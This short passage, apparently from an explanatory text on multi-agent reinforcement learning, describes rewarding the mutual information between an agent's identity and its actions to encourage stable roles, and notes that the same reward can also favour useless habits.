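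A designer could instead encourage lasting roles by rewarding mutual information between an agent's identity and its actions. If half the agents always go north and half always go south, an agent's identity gives 1 bit of information about where it will go. If every agent behaves alike, it gives none. Unlike the mutual information between teammates' actions, this quantity remains high when roles are completely fixed. But any consistent difference between agents raises it, including useless habits, so the task reward would have to steer them towards roles that help.
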